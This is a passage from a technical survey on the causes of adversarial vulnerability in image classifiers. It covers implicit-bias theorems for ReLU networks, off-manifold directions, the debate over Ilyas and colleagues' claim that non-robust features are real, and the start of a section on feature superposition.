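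Any non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, however robust the network is. The network's confidence changes continuously with the input, so if it is above 90% for one image, it is also above 90% for every image close enough to that one, in every direction. Networks differ in the size and shape of this set. The ellipsoid formula puts a ball of radius 1, which has all 3,072 dimensions, at an average squared distance of about 468 from a random image, nearly as large as for the ten-dimensional ellipsoid. Even the much larger ellipsoid in the simulations was about 7 away from a typical image, while a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. Dimension alone therefore does not explain why such small perturbations succeed.

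The fixed confidence threshold makes it harder to compare networks. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold therefore includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network, but only images that produce unusually high confidence for a robust one.

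Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 raises its confidence without changing its answers or its true robust accuracy. More images then pass the 90% mark, so the network's perceptual manifold grows and the search from noise can stop earlier. The measured dimension may therefore change even though the network is no easier to fool. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence on real images would remove this problem and show how much of the correlation comes from differences in confidence.

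## Does gradient training prefer fragile solutions to robust ones?

Photograph classifiers far more robust than the ones ordinary training produces seem possible. A large network can fit the same training set with many different settings of its weights, and some of these may be much more robust than others. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these settings rather than others that fit the data equally well, and theorists call this tendency its implicit bias. They usually study it to explain why trained networks do well on new data, but for some kinds of data they have proved that it also makes networks fragile.

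### A large margin in the wrong space

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network answers 1 if its score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The usual losses, such as the logistic loss, keep falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, and they never reach zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights after every answer is right. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 10 multiplies the scores by 100 but changes no answer, because the answers depend on the relative sizes of the weights.

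Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out where these relative sizes end up under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough for every training example to be right, they converge to a solution that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

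where θ stands for all the weights and biases, f for the score and yᵢ for the label. Such a solution tends to have large scores for the size of its weights, which theorists call a large margin in parameter space. (The conditions do not guarantee the smallest possible weights, just as a zero slope does not guarantee the lowest point of a curve.)

For a linear score w · x, the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 also give the largest margin in input space, meaning they put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. This is because the L2 distance from x to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖. In a network, the distance depends on how steeply the score changes with the input, and many small weights can add up to a steep slope.

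Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training inputs. Each has a single nonzero coordinate, a different one each time, with the value √d, and half of them belong to each class. A network with one ReLU unit per example can give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1 in two ways:

- Each unit has a weight of 2/√d on its own coordinate and a bias of −1, so it stays off until that coordinate passes √d/2.
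- Each unit has a weight of 1/√d and no bias.

The network without biases has smaller weights, so it has the larger margin in parameter space. But each of its units is at its threshold for all the other examples, so an attacker can switch on all d/2 units of the opposing class by pushing each one slightly. A perturbation of length 2√2, about 2.8, reverses the answer however large d is. In the network with biases, the opposing units stay off until the perturbation reaches √d/2, or 27.7 for 3,072 inputs.

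### A few clusters, worked through

Real classes usually contain several kinds of thing, as "animal" contains cats and horses. Suppose there are four clusters of inputs, centred one unit from the origin along four perpendicular axes. The first two belong to class 1 and the last two to class −1. A network with one unit per class can compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄).

At the first centre, (1, 0, 0, 0), its score is 1. If an attacker subtracts ¼ from x₁ and x₂ and adds ¼ to x₃ and x₄, both units output ½ and the score falls to zero. This perturbation has length ½.

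No classifier can protect all four centres beyond a distance of about 0.71. The point (½, 0, ½, 0) is that far from both the first centre and the third, and it can have only one label. A rule that picks the nearest centre reaches this limit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, derived both distances for any number of clusters K, half of them in each class in this example. The middle column adds a network with one ReLU unit per cluster and no biases:

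| Clusters | One unit per class, 1/√K | One unit per cluster, no biases, 1/√(1 + K/2) | Nearest centre, √2/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the linear score, with clusters in place of pixels. The attacker moves the input a little in every cluster's direction at once, and the effects add up. Giving each cluster its own unit hardly helps if the units still respond to such small movements.

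### What the theorems prove

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to fragile networks when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. If there are m training inputs of length √d, with a fixed share in each class, then adding or subtracting the same vector reverses the network's answer on all of them. That vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m). A network with one unit per example and suitable biases would withstand perturbations on the order of √d.

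The proof uses the optimality conditions, which force each unit's weights to be a weighted sum of training inputs, with plus signs for inputs from the class the unit supports and minus signs for the others. Suppose an attacker starts from an example of class 1, subtracts a small multiple of every training input in class 1 and adds the same multiple of every training input in class −1. This lowers the input to every unit that supports class 1 and raises the input to every unit that supports class −1. Some of the units that support class −1 may be off at the start, so the first part of the perturbation brings them up to their thresholds. The rest lowers the score from 1 to −1 or below.

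Because this direction depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every example and against every two-layer ReLU network that has converged on those data, whatever its width or starting weights. Unlike the theorems about random weights, this result explains why perturbations transfer between networks.

The guarantee covers only training examples, and few of them. For random inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem's condition holds only for training sets of fewer than ten examples. In experiments, the effect persisted well beyond that limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random examples, with d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the network's answers on all of these. Changing the width from 100 units to 8,000 made almost no difference.

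Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their data come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. They compared two networks of the same kind, both with two layers of weights and ReLU units:

- A network built by hand, with one unit per cluster and a negative bias on each, withstands perturbations of length √d/8 on almost all inputs.
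- A network at the end point of gradient flow also classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation with a length of about √(d/k) fools it.

The gap between them grows as √k. Gradient flow avoids overfitting here even when the network has far more weights than there are examples, so the same bias produces both the good accuracy and the fragility.

The theorem is about very high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, its condition allows at most nine clusters, even if the centres are perpendicular and a typical input is only a distance of 1 from its centre. The perturbation size it predicts also fits photographs poorly. A standard CIFAR-10 network fails under perturbations less than 2% of the length of a mid-grey picture. A network that averages K clusters fails at 1/√K of the input's length, so it would have to average more than 2,500 clusters to be that fragile. The ten classes of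 CIFAR-10 probably don't contain that many clusters at nearly right angles to one another.

### Why units learn averages

Min and Vidal trace the fragility to the beginning of training. If the starting weights are very small, each unit's weight vector at first barely grows, but it changes direction. For a unit that supports class 1, the vector turns toward the sum of the class 1 inputs that currently activate the unit, and away from any class −1 inputs that activate it. With an ordinary ReLU, all of these inputs have equal influence, however well they match the unit's weights.

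Suppose a unit's weights have a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster centre of its class and 0.3 with another. With a ReLU, both centres pull on the unit equally, so it turns toward their average. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises a positive input to the power p and rescales the result, which makes each centre's pull proportional to its cosine to the power p − 1. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or four to one, and the unit turns further toward the first centre. With p = 2, the pulls are two to one, the same ratio as the cosines, so they favour neither the average nor the first centre.

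For ordinary ReLUs, Min and Vidal only conjectured that training ends with averages. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved it for gradient descent from small starting weights, with the second layer fixed. After a finite number of steps, every unit is close to the average of its class's cluster centres. The proof requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters.

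Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict each input's cluster instead of its class, and added up the cluster probabilities within each class to predict one of the two classes. They proved that each unit now aligns with a single cluster centre and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations on the order of √d. They also constructed a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still about as fragile as the averaging network. So with cluster labels, gradient descent finds the robust solution even though a fragile one also fits the data.

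They tested the idea on real images by training ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, either with the usual ten labels or with only two, one for the first five classes and one for the rest. When both networks were attacked on the two-class task, the one trained on ten labels was more robust. Training on finer labels also improved robustness when classifying handwritten digits as even or odd. The comparison is fairly clean because the images and architecture stayed the same. But standard CIFAR-10 networks already have ten labels, and standard ImageNet networks have 1,000, and both still fail almost completely under attack. If averaging is the main cause of their fragility, they must be averaging over kinds of image much finer than the existing labels.

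### When ordinary training finds a robust solution

The conjecture about polynomial ReLUs also turned out to be right. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies data from round Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. It proves that gradient flow with any p above 2 comes close to the best possible robustness, a distance of √2/2, without training on adversarial examples. The theorem assumes tight clusters with equal numbers of examples, a squared loss and small starting weights. In an experiment with 20 clusters and 2,000 inputs, a network with p = 3 came close to the limit, while an ordinary ReLU network, a deeper network, a network with tanh units and a linear classifier all fell well short.

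In the 2024 experiments, polynomial ReLUs also made shallow networks more robust on handwritten digits and on image features from a pretrained network. But on the digits, the units did not learn to recognise individual digits, which the theory would suggest they should. The improvement may therefore have another cause. Min and Vidal observed that the hidden layer kept more variety among images of the same class, which could explain it.

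Even if the implicit bias favours a robust solution, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with one input and two ReLU units, trained on two examples, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0. They proved that gradient descent converges to this boundary, but that the distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps. This distance equals the difference between the two biases divided by the difference between the two weights. The numerator converges to a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as ln t.

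In about 10% of successful runs, the bias difference settles at 1 or more. To bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, the weight difference must then reach at least 100, which takes on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps at the step size in their simulations. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum. But with a bias difference of 1, the boundary is only about 0.1 from its best position after a million steps, so the network has about 90% of the possible robustness by then. In this small case, slow convergence reduces robustness much less than averaging over many clusters does.

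Adversarial training has its own implicit bias. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers and L-infinity perturbations, adversarial training converges to the classifier with the largest L2 margin on the perturbed examples. This holds at any constant step size, as long as a linear classifier can separate those examples. One case in the paper has two points of the same class, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), a boundary through the origin and a perturbation budget of ¼. Ordinary training ends with weights in a 2:1 ratio, and changing each coordinate of the first point by 0.42 is enough to reach the boundary. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the first coordinate, which raises that distance to 0.5.

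### Directions in which the data do not vary

The cluster theorems concern perturbations built from the data. Fragility can also come from starting weights that training leaves unchanged in directions outside the span of the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that if the data lie in a linear subspace, the trained network still has large gradients perpendicular to it, and small perturbations in those directions change the network's answers.

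Suppose that in the random two-layer network described earlier, the data leave half of the d dimensions unused, training changes only the first layer, and half of the units are on for a given input. The leftover weights then give the score a slope of about 0.5 in the steepest unused direction, so a step of about 2 in that direction reduces a score of 1 to zero. That step is much shorter than the input, whose length is about √d, or 55 when d = 3,072.

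Starting with first-layer weights a tenth as large makes the leftover slope a tenth as steep, so an attacker needs a step ten times as long if the final score is the same. Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can make networks more robust in the unused directions. The leftover slope also matters less and less if training continues for long enough. At the end point of gradient flow, each unit's weights are a sum of training inputs, so a perturbation perpendicular to all the inputs has no effect. The fragility caused by averaging over clusters is different because it persists at that end point.

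Many researchers assume that photographs lie near a curved, low-dimensional set called the data manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first moves the decision boundary close to this manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up just on the correct side. In this model, an attacker can cross the boundary with a short step roughly perpendicular to the manifold. The altered image looks the same to a person because it has not moved toward natural images of another class. Using generative networks to approximate the manifold, Shamir and colleagues found that perturbations confined to it had to be longer than unrestricted ones.

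The measurements by Paiton and colleagues only partly fit this picture. They found that the boundary between a test image and a nearby adversarial example is more curved than the boundary between two test images, as dimples would suggest. But they also found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which would make the boundary more curved if the dimples stayed the same width. For this expectation to be consistent with the flatter boundary, the dimples would have to become much wider or merge.

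Off-manifold directions may also explain why robust networks have gradients that look meaningful. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. The gradient then lies mostly along the manifold, so adding it to a picture changes the picture in ways that natural pictures vary. The argument applies whether the robustness comes from adversarial training, added noise or a penalty on gradients. The argument also implies that too much robustness does harm, because the network becomes insensitive to changes along the manifold that distinguish the classes.

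### Errors among natural-looking inputs

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so projecting inputs back onto it would not fully remove the problem. In networks trained on two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the inner sphere itself, where the data are.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for such errors in images. They rendered letters from many fonts with known shifts and distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. For other datasets, they approximated it with generative networks. Ordinary attacks produced images off the manifold, but searching over the generator's inputs instead of the pixels produced misclassified images on it. These behaved like ordinary mistakes on new images. More training data made them rarer, and training on them improved accuracy. Robustness to ordinary attacks did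 not simply follow accuracy. A theory of unused directions therefore needs a separate explanation for on-manifold errors, and a shortage of training data is a plausible one.

The perturbations in the cluster theorems are harder to classify. They lie within the subspace spanned by the cluster centres, so they don't involve any unused directions. Yet they move an input into the empty space between the clusters, where natural inputs almost never occur. Whether they leave the manifold depends on whether it is defined as the whole subspace or only the clusters. Researchers need to choose a definition before experiments that sort perturbations into "on" and "off" can distinguish the two theories.

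### Shaping the hidden layers directly

Training can also control how a network arranges images internally. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained three hidden layers one after another, freezing each before training the next. One part of each layer's loss sets a target ratio between two totals: the squared distances between images of different classes and the squared distances between images of the same class. The rest is an ordinary classification loss, computed through a temporary random output layer. On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the network was about as accurate as one trained by standard backpropagation, and it lost accuracy more slowly under random noise and the fast gradient sign method.

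This is weak evidence that the internal geometry causes vulnerability. The network's tanh units flatten out for large inputs, which can leave a one-step attack without a useful gradient. The comparison also changed both the loss and whether the network was trained layer by layer. Training the usual way with the same geometric loss, and attacking with many steps of PGD, would help separate these explanations.

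Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to compact classes whose internal representations vary in few directions. In Min and Vidal's digit experiments, however, the more robust networks spread their hidden activations over more directions. Both findings could hold if robustness comes from shrinking each cluster within a class while keeping the clusters apart. Experiments with the geometric loss cannot test this, because the loss treats all images of a class alike.

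## Are adversarial perturbations real patterns in the data?

In the cluster theorems, an attacker fools a network by moving an input slightly toward every cluster of the wrong class, so the perturbation consists of patterns that really distinguish the classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues similarly argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label, even on new images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the faint patterns with a tiny change.

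### Useful patterns and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a data feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the usefulness of a feature is its correlation with the label, E[ y f(x) ]. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

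E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ]

A feature is robust if this number is above zero. It is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is positive and its robust usefulness is negative.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with both kinds. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak coordinates, each equal to a small shift in the direction of the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and the shift is 2/√d, or 0.02. The sign of a single weak coordinate then matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 keeps the shift at 0.02 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The shift is now two standard deviations, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the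 time.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.04, twice the shift, turns the shift from 0.02 to −0.02. The average is then right only 2.3% of the time, while the strong coordinate hardly changes:

| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| One weak coordinate | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0.02 | −0.02 |
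| Average of the weak coordinates | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the shift is at least 4/√d, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives above 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs but below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. More data would not make ordinary training robust here, because the fragile classifier is more accurate on unaltered inputs.

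Ilyas and colleagues analysed a second artificial task, which may explain why robust networks have more readable gradients. The inputs of two classes are normally distributed, with opposite means and the same variances. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so a coordinate where the classes differ only slightly still gets a large weight if its variance is small enough. If the means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each mean.

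In their analysis, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. If λ is 1, the weights become 0.38 and 0.095. The boundary moves to 0.99 from each mean, and accuracy falls to 84.7%. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two means shrinks from 83 degrees to 8. If photographs behave in the same way, the gradient of a robust network should follow the large, visible differences between classes, and that of a standard network the small, regular ones.

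### Filtering the training images

To test their account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list these features, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter:

1. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels, in 1,000 gradient steps, until its activations in the filter's last layer before the class scores nearly matched those of the first image.
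2. They gave the adjusted image the label of the first image.
3. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The randomly chosen image has nothing to do with the label, so whatever remains of it cannot help to predict the label. Only the patterns that the robust network responds to should still be useful. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The budgets in this table are L2 norms:

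| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at 0.25 | Attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

When only the training images were changed, ordinary training produced a partly robust network, though it was much less robust than one produced by adversarial training. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to filter the images.

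Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. At the L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on filtered images kept a robust accuracy of 18.93%, close to the original result. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, they measured 12.37% in one experiment and 3.52% in another, and concluded that the supposedly robust features are not robust. But the L-infinity budget allows an L2 change of up to 0.87, so this test was harder than the original. Training on the filtered images does make networks more robust, but the effect is modest and shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

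### Learning from the wrong labels

The second experiment leaves the images almost unchanged and makes the labels look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard network. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in a fixed list, so that every cat had the target "deer". They then altered the image with PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify it as the target. They labelled each altered image with its target, trained a new network on these pairs, and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

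With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the fixed list, it classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed list.

The fixed list is the more demanding test because a network that learned the visible patterns in this training set would mislabel the test images, calling every cat a deer. The new network gave such shifted answers for 16.2% of the test images, far fewer than it got right. When the researchers made the perturbations against a robust network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of the images and the correct one for 5.8%.

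The online journal Distill then invited other researchers to comment. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment. The remaining disagreement was about how to interpret the result.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that robust features might also help the new network. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because a perturbation that can change it by only 0.1 cannot reverse it. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but perturbing each image toward its assigned label restores a little of that correlation, and a network can learn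 from it. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy on real test images was 23.5% after training on the random targets, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed list. This leakage therefore explains part of the result with random targets, but probably not the result with the fixed list.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network without teaching another. The attack takes steps that make the network under attack more confident in the target class and, at the same time, make ten other networks more confident in the correct class. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with targets from the fixed list:

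| Perturbation | Reaches the target on the attacked network | Reaches the target on a new network | After training on the altered images: correct answers | After training on the altered images: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

So some adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of a single network, but they may still contain useful features. The attack raises the other networks' confidence in the correct class, so it may add patterns of that class. This would strengthen the link between a cat's appearance and the label "deer", which could help explain why the new network gave more shifted answers than it did with PGD. Even with PGD, shifted answers outnumbered correct ones here, the opposite of the result at the smaller L2 budget. Whether a network relies more on faint patterns or visible ones therefore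 depends on how the perturbations were made.

Nakkiran also gave an example of vulnerability without fragile patterns in the data. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it robustly. A ResNet18 was also robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including most of the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image.

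Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that standard attacks do exploit such features, so removing a network's other faults will not make it robust. The experiments support this weaker claim well, but it does not specify how much of the vulnerability comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing data features.

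The formal definition does not settle which patterns count as features of the data. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. Suppose the strong coordinate from the earlier example is added to a variable with variance 1 that is unrelated to the label and can be moved by 5 by an attacker. After rescaling, the sum has a usefulness of 0.64 and a robust usefulness of −2.9, even though everything useful in it is robust.

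The experiment with the fixed list is evidence against this kind of mixture. With such a mixture, an attacker would change mainly the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to give shifted answers.

Nakkiran raises a more basic objection, which is that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. For every robust feature, another function agrees with it on all natural images but changes abruptly near them. The definition therefore cannot explain why some datasets produce more vulnerable networks than others. To make it informative, researchers would have to restrict it to functions that networks tend to learn.

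### Why can a network learn from perturbations?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that networks can learn from mislabelled images even without adversarial perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

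Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but add that the second network would do badly on new images unless the first network's associations were useful there. They also note that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the first network's answers just as well, yet a second network trained on those images does not learn to classify correctly.

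The previous section's results on gradient flow suggest how perturbations could carry this information. Since each first-layer unit's weights become a weighted sum of training inputs, the gradient with respect to the input is also a weighted sum of training inputs. A perturbation toward "deer" may therefore contain faint copies of many deer images, even if it looks like random noise.

A simple linear learner shows how these faint copies can outweigh the visible image. Suppose there are N perpendicular inputs xᵢ of length √d with labels yᵢ, each 1 or −1, and let v be the unit vector along Σ yᵢxᵢ. Each input gets a new random label and is shifted by ε, along v if that label is 1 and against v if it is −1. The learner's weights are the average of each new label times its altered input. When the learner is tested on an original input whose new label was wrong, the visible image pushes the score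 toward the wrong answer by d/N, and the perturbations push it toward the right answer by ε√(d/N). The perturbations therefore outweigh the image if ε is greater than √(d/N). With 1,000 inputs of 3,072 coordinates, this threshold is about 1.75, or 3% of an input's length. Such a small shift is enough because all 1,000 altered inputs contain the same pattern, while each visible image occurs only once.

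*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) develops a theory of this effect for networks with one hidden layer and mutually perpendicular inputs. It shows that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information for a new network to generalise. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches the one from ordinary training except in specific regions. Photographs are not mutually perpendicular, but a similar result holds for wide two-layer networks with any data distribution.

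This mechanism also means that recovering the original labels from perturbations does not prove that those labels follow a real pattern. In the linear example, the learner would recover the original labels even if coin tosses had decided them. Wallace gives a similar case with 32 random points in a plane and random labels. A network trained only on adversarial versions of these points, with the wrong labels, got 23 of the 32 original labels right. The evidence for real patterns in photographs is therefore the accuracy on test images that neither network saw in training.

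Perturbations can also be easy to learn without containing anything from the data. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by their labels even if the attacked two-layer network has random weights. In the random ReLU network described earlier, they are separable because of the shared direction that also gives a universal perturbation. This may help explain why a new network learns perturbations so easily, but it doesn't explain why the network then recognises real deer.

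Artificial data can make learning from wrong labels look easier than it is. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on two normally distributed classes even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data so that almost all the labels are effectively wrong. According to the paper, this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

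### Do the patterns help in other learning tasks?

Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They took CIFAR-10 images filtered by a standard network, like those in the control experiment above, and trained networks on them in four ways:

- ordinary supervised learning, which predicts labels;
- contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered versions of the same image;
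- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which removes added noise.

The last three methods do not use labels, so the researchers then trained a linear classifier on the internal representations and tested it on real images. They divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached when trained on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images filtered by a robust network and 0.307 for images filtered by a standard network, although supervised learning did well on the latter. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

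The experiment shows that methods trained without labels mostly ignore these patterns, but it does not show that the patterns are not real. An image filtered by a standard network still looks largely like the random image it started from. A network trained to fill in missing parts can reduce its error by representing that visible content, but gains little from keeping a faint pattern that barely affects the pixels. The visible content is unrelated to the label, so a linear classifier that relies on it will fail. A pattern can predict labels on new images, as the 43.7% result indicates, even if it is useless for reconstructing them.

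### What the account predicts about transfer

If two networks use the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. In the task with weak coordinates, how well this works depends on how many coordinates the two classifiers share. Suppose each classifier averages 5,000 of the 10,000 weak coordinates. Whichever coordinates it uses, it learns real patterns from the same data and reaches 92.1% accuracy. An attacker who knows only the first classifier changes each of that classifier's 5,000 coordinates by 0.04. The second classifier's accuracy falls to 7.9% if it uses the same coordinates and to 50% if it shares half of them, but stays at 92.1% if it shares none.

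Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on the fixed-list images made against a ResNet-50. They also trained one of each on ordinary data and measured how often perturbations made against the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-list images were also easier to fool. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images. But five architectures is a small sample, and those most like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

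Transfer between networks also depends on the training task. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. Shared data are therefore not enough for transfer, and the training objective helps determine which patterns a network uses.

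Targeted attacks are a harder test for the account. If a perturbation adds real patterns of the target class, other networks that use those patterns should also predict that class. PGD perturbations often transferred this way between ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, targeted perturbations made against one large network almost never made another predict the target class. Explaining this by saying that the ImageNet networks use different patterns is ad hoc unless someone measures the patterns independently.

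The definitions don't determine which of the many useful patterns a network will learn. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures. In Min and Vidal's cluster experiments, networks with polynomial ReLUs and networks with ordinary ones learned solutions of very different robustness from the same data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, object that the account makes few quantitative predictions about attacks, and look for the missing mechanism in how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis also look there, and interpret the experiment with wrong labels as evidence that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful internal features.

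## Does storing many features in few dimensions cause vulnerability?

An internal feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer stores more than m features. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker may be able to cause errors by making many of these small interferences add up.

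### How interference adds up

Suppose a layer stores n features along directions v₁ to vₙ, each of length 1, and an input activates feature i with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference. Each overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is zero if they are perpendicular.

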